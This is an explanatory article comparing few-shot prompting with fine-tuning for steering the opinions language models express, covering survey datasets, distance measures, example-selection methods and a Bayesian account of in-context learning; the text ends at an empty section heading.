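# Steering the opinions of language models with few-shot examples, compared with fine-tuning

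## What does it mean to control the opinions a language model expresses?

Opinion steering means getting a language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to express an opinion someone has chosen or the mix of opinions a group of people holds. Survey researchers do this to pretest questionnaires and to estimate the views of subgroups that their samples barely reach. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses. Companies do it because their users disagree about politics, religion and manners, and a model with one fixed outlook serves some of them badly. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model simulates American demographic groups, notes that the technique can also be misused to fabricate what looks like representative public opinion.

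*Few-shot conditioning* steers a model by putting a few examples of the wanted opinions into the prompt. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model further on target answers, and *preference-based fine-tuning* trains it further on comparisons between better and worse answers. All three methods change the probabilities that the model assigns to the next piece of text.

### How a prompt becomes an opinion

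A language model takes in a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes roughly a hundred of these steps. Developers set the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a *pretrained model*. Most models that the public uses have been trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, and are called *instruction-tuned models*.

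A language model responds to a question of opinion as it does to any other prompt, by assigning a probability to each possible next token. If a prompt contains a survey question with answers lettered A to D and stops where the answer should begin, the model might give a probability of 0.08 to A, 0.40 to B, 0.02 to C and almost nothing to D, and spread the other half over tokens that are not answers. Discarding that half and rescaling the rest to sum to one gives an answer of 16% A, 80% B and 4% C. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used this procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, counted refusals separately, and called the result the model's opinion distribution.

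Besides reading a model's token probabilities, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models write thirty answers, as if polling thirty people, or state the percentages directly. These methods can give very different results. In one test, the researchers told a model how a coin was biased and had it simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails did not match the bias, while the stated percentages and the strings of thirty flips came much closer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) calls the token probabilities a model's "behavior distribution" and the stated percentages its "knowledge distribution". The two can differ even on which answer is most common, so a model may describe a group's views well and still give a different answer when it has to pick one.

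Work on steering can leave open whether a model that answers B with a probability of 80% *believes* B, because researchers can measure which opinions it expresses, and how often, either way. Santurkar and colleagues speak of the opinions of language models for brevity, but they think the output reflects the people who helped design the model, not opinions of the model's own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pretrained model to an author. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to model what each of them wants and knows, and a reader can sensibly discuss the characters' beliefs without deciding anything about the author's mind. On their account, the assistant in a chatbot is another such character. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into scheming by AI systems, compares the model to an actor instead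 and is more sceptical, arguing that prompts can cast a model in so many roles that it is contested whether it can be credited with beliefs at all.

### Examples, target answers and comparisons

Few-shot conditioning needs the least data. Each example, or *shot*, is usually a question with an answer, a stated opinion or a set of percentages. For instance, Meister and colleagues gave the model the five survey questions most similar to a new one, with a group's real answer shares for each, and had it estimate the group's answer to the new question. The examples leave the weights unchanged. They alter only the text that the model continues, and so the probabilities of what follows, and removing them restores the old behaviour. Marks and colleagues recall an early demonstration of how much examples can change a model's behaviour, in which a prompt of fourteen sample conversations turned a model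 that had only learned to predict text into a rudimentary assistant. A *persona prompt* also leaves the weights unchanged, but it only names or describes the person or group, without giving examples of their opinions.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to give target answers to a set of prompts. The change persists in every later conversation without examples in the prompt, but fine-tuning takes far more data than few-shot prompting. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) started from 469 survey questions and the share of Americans who gave each answer. It used GPT-3.5 to rephrase the questions in various styles and write a reply supporting each answer, which produced 14,321 training items in the smaller version of the dataset and 176,905 in the larger.

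SFT can in principle teach a model either a single view or a distribution of views. If 56% of the training answers to a question are "somewhat good", the training penalty is smallest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.56. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) considered this property promising for representing a population, but were unsure how well training on survey data would carry over to new questions.

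Preference-based fine-tuning needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred over the other. OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* specifies a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred output for each training item. In the older form of the method, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The guide recommends supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred answers first, so in practice SFT and DPO are often two stages of one procedure.

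A preference pair records only that one answer was preferred to another. If 56% of people would give the first answer and 8% the second, the pairs can reflect those shares only through how often each answer is the preferred one. Pairs from people who disagree also push the model's weights in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues sampled the preferred answers in proportion to the national shares and the rejected answers at random, but they argue that conflicting pairs can still offset one another in the DPO loss, which favors the majority view.

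Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, or a company willing to run the training. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Most users of OpenAI's models will then be able to steer them only through the prompt. All the methods can still be used on models whose developers publish the weights.

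### A position, a person or a population

The simplest target is one stated position, such as the view that the European Union is handling climate change badly. Someone checks the result by reading the text and judging whether it takes that side. A harder target is one person's answers. The model has to pick the options that person picked, on questions whose answers were not in the prompt or the training data. For a group, the target is its *opinion distribution*, the share of the group that chooses each answer. No single reply can be right or wrong in this case, so the distribution has to be compared with the model's probabilities or with a large batch of its replies.

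In a related distinction, Sorensen and colleagues call a model *steerably pluralistic* if its responses faithfully reflect a supplied perspective, and *distributionally pluralistic* if it is as likely to give each answer as a reference population is. The categories overlap when the supplied perspective is that of a population, as it usually is in survey work.

Success with one kind of target does not guarantee success with another. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works on the subject, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that predicting individuals accurately does not show that a model covers a population, and that fitting a population well does not guarantee a good fit to any one member. A model can also match a population as a whole while being wrong about the groups within it. They describe a hypothetical question on which 80% of one group and 20% of another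 group of equal size choose answer A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers reproduces the overall 50-50 split exactly, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

### Controllability and fidelity

*Controllability* is how reliably a model expresses the opinion it was asked or conditioned to express. *Fidelity* is how closely the expressed opinions match those the target person, party or group really holds. Researchers can check controllability using only the model and the request, but to check fidelity they need independent evidence of the target's opinions.

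Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, give an example of a prompt that strongly changes a model's answer without making it match the opinions of the intended group. They asked one of Anthropic's models a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no further instruction, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%. But only about 31% of real Russians had given that answer, and 42.1% had chosen "morally acceptable", to which the steered model gave a probability of 0.5%. The model's figure for "morally unacceptable" was therefore about 30 points too low before steering and about 43 points too high afterwards. Averaged over all the questions, the same kind of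 prompt did bring the model's answers closer to those of people in the named country, so steering can improve the match on average while making it worse on some questions.

Close agreement can also occur without control. *Speak vs. Know* compares the percentages that the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct states, without any steering, with the real answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia is the second-closest match because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and an even spread is easy to resemble. *Readable, Faithful, Used* reports a clearer failure of control. Replacing the entire demographic identity in a naturally worded prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and this small movement did not reliably go towards the new group's real views.

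Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real ones before and after steering, and subtracting the second distance from the first. A positive result means that steering moved the model closer to the group, and a negative one means that it made the match worse. For the single answer "morally unacceptable", the result in the Russian case is about minus 13 points. Wu and Bodhwani also want the check to include questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that produces differences there is exaggerating them.

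### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Evidence about people's opinions usually comes from two sets of survey questions, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as widely used.

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, run by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to privacy and health, and each poll typically had thousands of respondents. The data include each person's answers and demographic details, so one can compute an opinion distribution for the whole country or for any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The dataset is in English and covers only the United States. Santurkar and colleagues offered it as a way to probe models' opinions and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately,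 since an exact match to public opinion is not always desirable.

Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a research project on beliefs and values around the world. The dataset lets researchers compare a model's answers with the share of a country's respondents who chose each option, but it doesn't show how groups within the country disagree.

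Neither collection is ideal. Pollsters wrote the questions for people, and Durmus and colleagues caution that a measure designed for human respondents may have limited validity for a model. The answers are also public. Bang and colleagues note that models may have seen some of the results during training, so a good score could come from memory. In December 2026 they still included both collections among their seven survey programmes, but they added 250 questions from polls that took place in October and November 2026, after every model in their study had been trained.

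### Two distances on one question

A question from GlobalOpinionQA, which Yao and colleagues also use as an example, shows how the scoring works. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2021 Global Attitudes Survey* (2021) asked people in 17 countries and territories how good a job the European Union was doing on climate change. Among Americans, 6% answered "very good", 56% "somewhat good", 24% "somewhat bad" and 8% "very bad", while 6% did not know or refused to answer. A hypothetical model always answers "somewhat good".

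*Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where y runs over the possible answers. It goes from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The model's differences from the Americans are 0.06, 0.44, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.06. They add up to 0.88, and half of that is 0.44, which is simply the share of Americans who did not give the commonest answer.

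*Jensen-Shannon distance* takes more steps. One first averages the two distributions to get a midpoint M, here (0.03, 0.78, 0.12, 0.04, 0.03). Then one measures how far each distribution lies from M with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y))

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the average of the two results. For the Americans, the share of each answer that the model never gives is twice that answer's share in M, so the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1, and these four answers contribute 0.44 in all. "Somewhat good" contributes 0.56 × log₂(0.56/0.78), or −0.268, which brings the total to 0.172. The model has only one term, log₂(1/0.78), or 0.358. The average of the two totals is 0.265, and its square root is about 0.52.

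| Answer | Americans, 2021 | Always the majority answer | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Somewhat good | 0.56 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Somewhat bad | 0.24 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Very bad | 0.08 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Don't know or refused | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| *Total variation from the Americans* | 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| *Jensen-Shannon distance from the Americans* | 0 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Giving every answer an equal share requires no knowledge of anyone's opinion, yet it scores better on both measures than always giving the most common answer. Meister and colleagues found the same ranking across their whole benchmark, where equal shares had an average TV of 0.36. The Germans in Pew's survey answered 8%, 41%, 36%, 11% and 4%, a TV of 0.17 from the Americans. The majority-only model is more than twice as far from American opinion. It also gives the same answer for both countries, because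 "somewhat good" was the most common answer in all 17 places.

A model that always gives the majority answer represents the country poorly, but it is the best way to predict one American's answer when only the national shares are known. Always guessing "somewhat good" would be right 56% of the time. Guesses drawn at random in the true proportions would be right only 38% of the time (the sum of the squared shares), even though they represent the group perfectly.

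Published Jensen-Shannon figures are comparable only if they use the same quantity and logarithm base. The distance of 0.52 becomes 0.43 with natural logarithms in place of base 2, and some authors report the *divergence*, the value before the square root, which is 0.27 in base 2. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both the quantity and the base. TV depends only on how many points a model misplaces, while the Jensen-Shannon distance also depends on which answers gain or lose them. Suppose a model matches the American shares except that it moves six points from "somewhat bad" to "somewhat good". Both distances are then about 0.06. If it takes the six points from "very good" instead, leaving that answer with none, TV is still 0.06, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.18.

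Both measures ignore the order of the answers. Moving ten percentage points from "somewhat good" to "very good" gives a TV of 0.10, and so does moving them to "very bad", though the second error is plainly worse. Santurkar and colleagues therefore scored OpinionQA with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how many steps each share moves along the scale and would be twice as large for the second error. They convert it into a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Durmus and colleagues also report similarity, as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, while Meister and colleagues report plain TV, on which 0 is a perfect match.

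## How is a prompt of example opinions built?

A few-shot prompt for steering opinions usually starts with an instruction, followed by the examples and a new question, and stops where the model's answer should begin. The kind of example determines how much the prompt can convey about the target. The sample prompts below are fictional, and all end by asking whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre.

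### Four layouts

In the layout that Yao and colleagues used, an example consists of a question, a label for the belief and a reply in the spirit of that label:

> Question: What do you make of shops staying open until midnight? Answer: (Somewhat good) It would help people who work late, as long as the staff agree to it.
>
> Question: How well is the army prepared for a flood? Answer: (Not well at all) They were two days late last time, and nothing has changed since.
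>
> *(one to three more)*
>
> Question: Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre? Answer:

The questions are unrelated because Yao and colleagues drew them at random. They used three examples for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019 that accepts only short inputs, and five for GPT-4o and the open research model Pythia-2.8B. Their template has one line of instruction, which describes the model as a helpful assistant that can produce the same format as the examples. The template names no country and lists no permitted answers, so the model has to infer both and can make mistakes. For the question about the European Union's work on climate change, for example, GPT-4o labelled one reply "Yes", which is not one of that question's five answers, and wrote about new job opportunities.

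Meister and colleagues name the group and give its full opinion distribution on each of five similar questions:

> Here is how people aged 65 and over have answered similar questions.
>
> Should the government spend more on buses and trains? Yes 61%, No 30%, Not sure 9%
>
> Should petrol taxes rise? Yes 22%, No 70%, Not sure 8%
>
> *(three more)*
>
> Estimate the share of people aged 65 and over who would choose each answer: Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre? Yes, No, Not sure

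Human participants also did this task. Their version shows the new question both before and after the examples, so that they know what to look for as they read.

The third layout contains the earlier answers of one person:

> A person has given these answers. Should petrol taxes rise? No. Should the speed limit in towns fall? Yes. Should the state build more nuclear power stations? Yes. How will this person answer the next question? Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre?

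In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) rewrote a respondent's past answers as a numbered list of statements, with or without a description of the person's age, income, religion and party. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) put nearly a whole questionnaire into the prompt, question by question, and had the model fill in the next answer.

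In the fourth layout, the examples are comments that members of a party wrote in their own words:

> You belong to the Harbour Party. Give your opinion on each issue.
>
> Free bus travel for pupils: "Families in the villages already pay twice, once in tax and once at the bus stop."
>
> *(more comments by party members)*
>
> Charging drivers to enter the centre:

Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, had about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament wrote for Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Their prompt tells the model to act as a Swiss policy adviser who belongs to a named party and to reply in German, French or Italian. They tried few-shot prompts with ChatGPT but do not report how many comments the prompts contained or how they chose them.

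### What five examples reveal about a group

In Pew's 2021 survey, 56% of Americans and 41% of Germans said that the European Union was doing a "somewhat good" job on climate change. If a prompt contains one answer from a random respondent in one of the two countries, and that answer is "somewhat good", the respondent is more likely to be American, but only by 0.56 to 0.41, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. Five answers, each to a different question on which the countries differ this much, would on average bring the odds to only about 4 to 3, because some of the answers would favor the wrong country.

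Single answers are even less useful for estimating percentages. With five answers to the *same* question, an estimate of a 56% share would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Yao and colleagues' prompts contain one answer to each of several different questions, so they show the format and perhaps the tone of a reply, but almost nothing about how a country divides on any of those questions, let alone on a new one.

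A full distribution removes this sampling problem. If 70% of a group oppose higher petrol taxes and 61% want more money for buses, a model can estimate opposition to a driving charge from two measured facts about the group. But the percentages don't show which opinions go together, such as whether the people who want more money for buses are also the ones who accept higher petrol taxes. One person's questionnaire shows such a combination, but not how common it is. A researcher can estimate the group's split by building a separate prompt for each of many respondents and averaging the predictions.

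Written comments contain reasons and vocabulary that the other layouts lack, but they can leave the writer's position unclear. One Swiss candidate, asked about cutting social benefits for large families and young adults, wrote only that it was important to look at the individual people or families concerned. A model could read that comment as support or opposition if the prompt didn't also include the candidate's yes or no answer.

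| Layout | One example holds | What it reveals about a group's split |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled replies (Yao and colleagues) | A question, a belief label and a reply | One answer out of the group's many |
| Answer distributions (Meister and colleagues) | A question and the share choosing each answer | The full split on that question |
| One person's answers (Hwang and colleagues; Haller and colleagues) | A question and that person's answer | Little by itself, but the full split if repeated for many people |
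| Written comments (Stammbach and colleagues) | An issue and a comment | One member's reasons, sometimes without a clear position |

### Questionnaire Modeling

Haller and colleagues developed *Questionnaire Modeling* to measure political bias more consistently, because a model asked a yes-or-no question on its own often changes its answer when the wording changes. They used Smartvote questionnaire answers from 192 of the 200 people elected to the lower house of the Swiss parliament in 2023. Each prompt contained 60 answers from one politician on issues such as the retirement age, nuclear power and relations with the EU, followed by one of seven statements of values, for instance that someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures. The researchers reduced graded answers to yes or no and left out politicians who were neutral on the final statement.

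The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. *Personalization accuracy* is the share of politicians for whom the model gave the higher probability to the politician's actual answer. *Bias* is the model's average probability of yes over all the politicians, minus the share who actually said yes. Before averaging, the researchers rescaled each pair of probabilities so that yes and no sum to one. If 55% agreed with a statement and the model's average probability of yes was 40%, the bias would be −15 points.

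Haller and colleagues repeated the test with 50 rewordings of each statement to see whether the examples also made the answers more consistent. They measured how much the bias varied across the rewordings with no examples, with the 60 questions and random answers, and with the 60 questions and the politicians' real answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average size of bias (points) | Variation: no examples | Variation: random answers | Variation: real answers |
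|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 48.8% | 12.8 | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 64.1% | 28.7 | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | 54.5% | 9.2 | – | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 83.9% | 9.4 | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, instruction-tuned | 88.8% | 5.0 | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B, pretrained | 35.1% | 50.8 | – | 3.6 | 1.9 |
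| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | 37.1% | 46.0 | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 30.8 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| *The more common answer every time* | 61.6% | | | | |

The dashes mark pretrained models that put too little probability on yes or no to be scored without examples.

The instruction-tuned versions of the two largest Llama models, 70B and 405B, clearly used the individual answers. Llama 3.1 405B predicted a politician's view correctly 88.8% of the time, 27 points better than always giving the more common answer. The other models, including GPT-3.5, did only slightly better than this rule or did worse. On two statements, about stay-at-home parenting and digitalization, the 70B model was exactly as accurate as the rule. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Members of parliament are probably easier to predict than voters, because most follow a party line.

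A model can have a low bias without following the examples, because it can come close to a parliament's overall split while telling its members apart no better than chance. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same average bias, 9.2 and 9.4 points, but their accuracies are 54.5% and 83.9%. The pretrained version gave "yes" a probability of about 55% almost regardless of who was answering, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, compared with 41 for the instruction-tuned version.

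Most of the gain in stability remained when the example answers were random, so much of it came from seeing sixty questions each followed by yes or no. Only the largest model gained much more from real answers, with its variation falling from 30.1 to 19.9 with random answers and to 11.5 with real ones. A steadier answer after adding examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken in the opinions they contain. But replacing random answers with real ones did shift the bias substantially in some cases and even reversed it, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B on the free market.

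### Similar, random or telling examples

Hwang and colleagues made an early attempt to select the opinions that matter for a given question. They first checked whether Americans with the same demographic traits share opinions, and found that pairs agreed only moderately. They scored around 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then sampled 100 respondents for each of the 15 topics in OpinionQA, treated a fifth of each person's answers as known, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 predict the rest. To find relevant opinions, they used *embeddings*, lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

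| What the prompt contained | Exact answer predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 opinions | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and the 3 most similar opinions | 53% |
| Demographics, ideology and the 8 most similar opinions | 54% |
| The 3 most similar opinions only | 51% |

Each figure is uncertain by about a point. Selecting the opinions raised accuracy by only two or three points over an unselected list, but used far fewer examples. Three well-chosen opinions alone worked as well as up to sixteen unselected ones with a full description of the person. The benefit of adding opinions depended on the topic. On guns, adding the eight most similar opinions to demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 51% to 63%, but on automation accuracy fell from 49% to 48%.

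Similar wording can also mislead a model. One respondent, a Black Democrat, had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given this response, the model wrongly predicted that they would also choose "does not describe me well" for "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement". Without that answer, the model had guessed correctly from race and party. Hwang and colleagues count this kind of mistake among the most common errors. The two questions look relevant to each other because they share a form and a set of answers, but many people answer them differently.

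In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) looked for the examples most characteristic of a target instead of those closest to the question. They used 99 personas, including personality traits, political views and moral beliefs, with 1,000 statements for each, half consistent with the persona and half against it. They asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say.

Their reasoning starts from the idea that a language model contains a mixture of many personas, and that the prompt shifts the weights in the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a persona φ after seeing a statement x is

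P(φ | x) = P(x | φ) P(φ) / P(x)

The prior P(φ) is the same whichever statement one picks, so the best example is the one with the highest ratio of P(x | φ) to P(x). To estimate the numerator, Choi and Li fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements from the persona's pool, which took less than a minute on one graphics processor. The score of a statement is then

δ(x) = log P(x) under the fine-tuned copy − log P(x) under the original model

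Suppose one statement has a log-probability of −40 under the copy and −52 under the original, and another has −25 and −27. The second is far more probable under both models, but the method picks the first because fine-tuning on the persona raised its log-probability by 12, compared with 2 for the second. The method puts the three statements with the largest increases into the prompt and reuses them for every question about that persona, whereas selection by similarity chooses new examples for each question.

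| Choice of three examples | Llama-2 7B, chat version | Vicuna 7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.7% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Most similar to the question | 84.6% | 71.5% | 55.9% |
| Highest likelihood ratio (PICLe) | 88.1% | 78.6% | 67.0% |

The figures are the share of answers that fit the persona. PICLe beat random choice by 6 to 9 points on all three models, while choosing by similarity helped on one and slightly hurt the other two. The models are old and small, and PICLe needs access to the weights and a round of fine-tuning, so it loses much of the convenience of prompting. Its targets also favour a fixed set of examples, because every statement in the pool is about the same persona. Opinion surveys, by contrast, cover topics from guns to health care, and an example typical of Republicans on guns may not help much with a question about vaccines.

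Meister and colleagues choose examples for both similarity and variety. They find the ten survey questions whose embeddings are closest to that of the new question, then keep the five with the most distinct answer distributions. Surveys often contain near-duplicate questions, and a model given one of them can score well by copying its percentages. The second step makes the test harder, but a pollster might not be able to repeat it. If "distinct" means different from the new question's own distribution, the pollster would need the answers that the model is supposed to estimate.

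Yao and colleagues chose their examples at random and acknowledge that the selection can be critical to performance. Better-chosen examples could therefore have improved their few-shot results.

### How many examples, and in what order?

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, varying the number of examples from 0 to 16. They targeted personality, sentiment and style rather than opinions, and specified each target at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest level of one target was to express autonomy, the next was to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific was to use the word "self-authored".

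At the two broader levels, the first few examples often brought most of the improvement, and further examples added little. For the most specific targets, adding examples typically helped less and sometimes lowered the score. Xu and colleagues think extra examples introduce incidental features of wording, which the model copies or which make an already strict requirement harder to meet.

They plotted these curves only for representative targets, but they compared zero with three examples across the whole benchmark. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how well each reply expressed the target on a scale from 0 to 4. With three examples, the average rating rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model, domain and level. At the finest level, it rose in seven of the nine combinations, and for Llama 3.1 8B's style targets it rose from 1.89 to 2.86. So a few examples often help with narrow targets too,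 and the warning seems to apply mainly to adding many more.

Taking a chosen side in a debate resembles the broad targets, so a handful of examples may be enough. The test included nothing like reproducing a group's percentages. Unlike the examples in opinion prompts, each example in the test also showed one answer that fitted the target and one that did not. But Hwang and colleagues' results on real opinions also suggest that a handful may be enough, since going from three relevant opinions to eight added about one point.

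The order of the examples also matters. Haller and colleagues shuffled their 60 examples six times, keeping the original last example in place in three of the shuffles. They also removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the examples, again with and without the original last one. In both tests, the last example strongly influenced the answer. Removing examples seemed to change the bias more than shuffling did, but the researchers could not tell whether the shorter prompt or the loss of particular questions caused this.

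The fixed order of examples is a weakness in Questionnaire Modeling itself. The examples follow the questionnaire, so the last one is always about whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality. Averaging over 192 politicians with different answers cannot remove the effect of that question's position. Giving each respondent a different random order would spread the influence over all 60 questions.

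### Answer format and chat layout

The model's answers largely take the same form as the answers in the examples. Without examples, the pretrained Llama 3.1 models spread their probability over many continuations, and usually neither "yes" nor "no" was among the ten most likely tokens. With sixty answered questions in the prompt, nearly all the probability went to those two words. If the examples are longer replies labelled by position, the model states its position in a label before writing the reply. A researcher can then count the labels to measure the distribution of opinions, and check separately whether each reply agrees with its label.

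For group percentages, the choice of format can matter more than the choice of model. Meister and colleagues measured the total variation distance between GPT-4's answers and the true distribution, averaged over persona and few-shot prompts. The distance was 0.229 when GPT-4 stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a string of thirty answers and 0.550 when they read its token probabilities. Part of the difference between the first two is unavoidable, because even thirty random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. Stated percentages avoid this sampling error, but they give only the group's shares, so simulating individual respondents requires a separate program to draw people's answers from them.

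Small models may fail to produce the requested format. In Meister and colleagues' trials, Llama-2 70B gave percentages in the correct format 97% of the time but wrote a valid string of thirty answers only 3% of the time. Llama-3 8B produced each format correctly in fewer than half of its attempts.

The same examples can go into a prompt as plain text or as a conversation. Hwang and colleagues used plain text, which presents the earlier answers as facts about a third person whose next choice the model has to predict. Haller and colleagues formatted each question as a user's message and each answer as the assistant's reply, so the sixty opinions look like the assistant's own earlier answers. An instruction-tuned model can continue the conversation consistently with those answers without being told to imitate anyone.

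Haller and colleagues used the conversation format for the pretrained models too, including the special markers that separate the speakers. Pretrained models have not been trained as assistants, so the format may account for some of their lower accuracy. The researchers did not test the same examples as plain text, so they could not measure this effect. They were surprised that GPT-3.5 was barely more accurate than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They speculate that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 not to follow earlier answers in a conversation too closely, to protect against users who fill a prompt with extreme replies to get more of them.

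## Why do examples change the opinion a model expresses?

A few examples can change a model's answer to a question that none of them mentions. One explanation, the *Bayesian account*, is that the model behaves as if it were inferring what kind of speaker produced the examples, and then answers as that speaker would. The name comes from Bayes' rule, which is used to revise a probability given new evidence.

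Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced the behaviour to the text that models learn from. A document tends to keep the same subject and point of view, so a model that picks these up early predicts the later words better. A letter to a newspaper that opens with an attack on fuel tax probably won't end by praising speed cameras. The examples in a few-shot prompt also share a hidden property, which the model can pick up in the same way. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text that was coherent in this way, and the models learned from examples in their prompts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, applies the idea to characters, arguing that simulating a person-like speaker is an effective way to predict text, so models learn to infer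 which speaker fits the context.

The account is about behaviour. It does not require a model to work through Bayes' rule.

### The odds on a speaker

Suppose the speaker either belongs to a target type *c*, such as opponents of new taxes, or does not (*c′*), and let *x* stand for the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possibility. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

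P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = P(c) / P(c′) × P(x | c) / P(x | c′)

The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, before any examples. The second is how many times likelier the examples are to come from the target type than from anyone else. If the examples are independent of one another once the speaker's type is fixed, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after N examples = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | c) / P(xᵢ | c′)]

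Each example adds a different amount of evidence to the starting value. If 80% of the target type and 40% of everyone else would agree with a statement, answering "yes" doubles the odds of the target type, and answering "no" cuts those odds to a third of what they were.

If the prior is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and each example doubles the odds, three examples bring the odds to 8 to 49, a probability of about 14%. Six bring them to 64 to 49, or 57%, and ten to 1,024 to 49, or 95%. Each example adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising by 12 points over the first three examples and by 43 over the next three. The same examples can therefore seem useless on a model with a low prior but decisive on one that starts closer to even odds.

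The formula also explains why Choi and Li choose examples by likelihood ratio. When they instead chose the statements to which Llama-2 already assigned the highest probability, only 71.8% of its answers fitted the persona, fewer than with random examples. For a persona interested in literature, these statements were bland, such as that books are an important part of the speaker's life.

### Testing the curve on up to 128 examples

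In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the log-odds formula to three instruction-tuned models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They used examples to steer the models toward five personas that the models rarely express by default, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each example was a question about whether the model would say a particular statement, followed by the persona's answer, yes or no. The researchers tested 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and for each number averaged the model's probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts.

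The averages followed S-shaped curves, but the evidence added up more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a power of N:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the value of further examples declines. With α = 0, every example counts equally. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so a hundred examples provide ten times as much evidence as one.

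Bigelow and colleagues added the exponent to Bayes' rule, which gives later examples as much weight as earlier ones if they are independent. They based it on earlier findings that a model's predictions improve as a power law of context length. Giving later examples less weight would make sense if the examples partly repeated one another, as many statements about the same trait do, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

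### Changing the prior from inside the model

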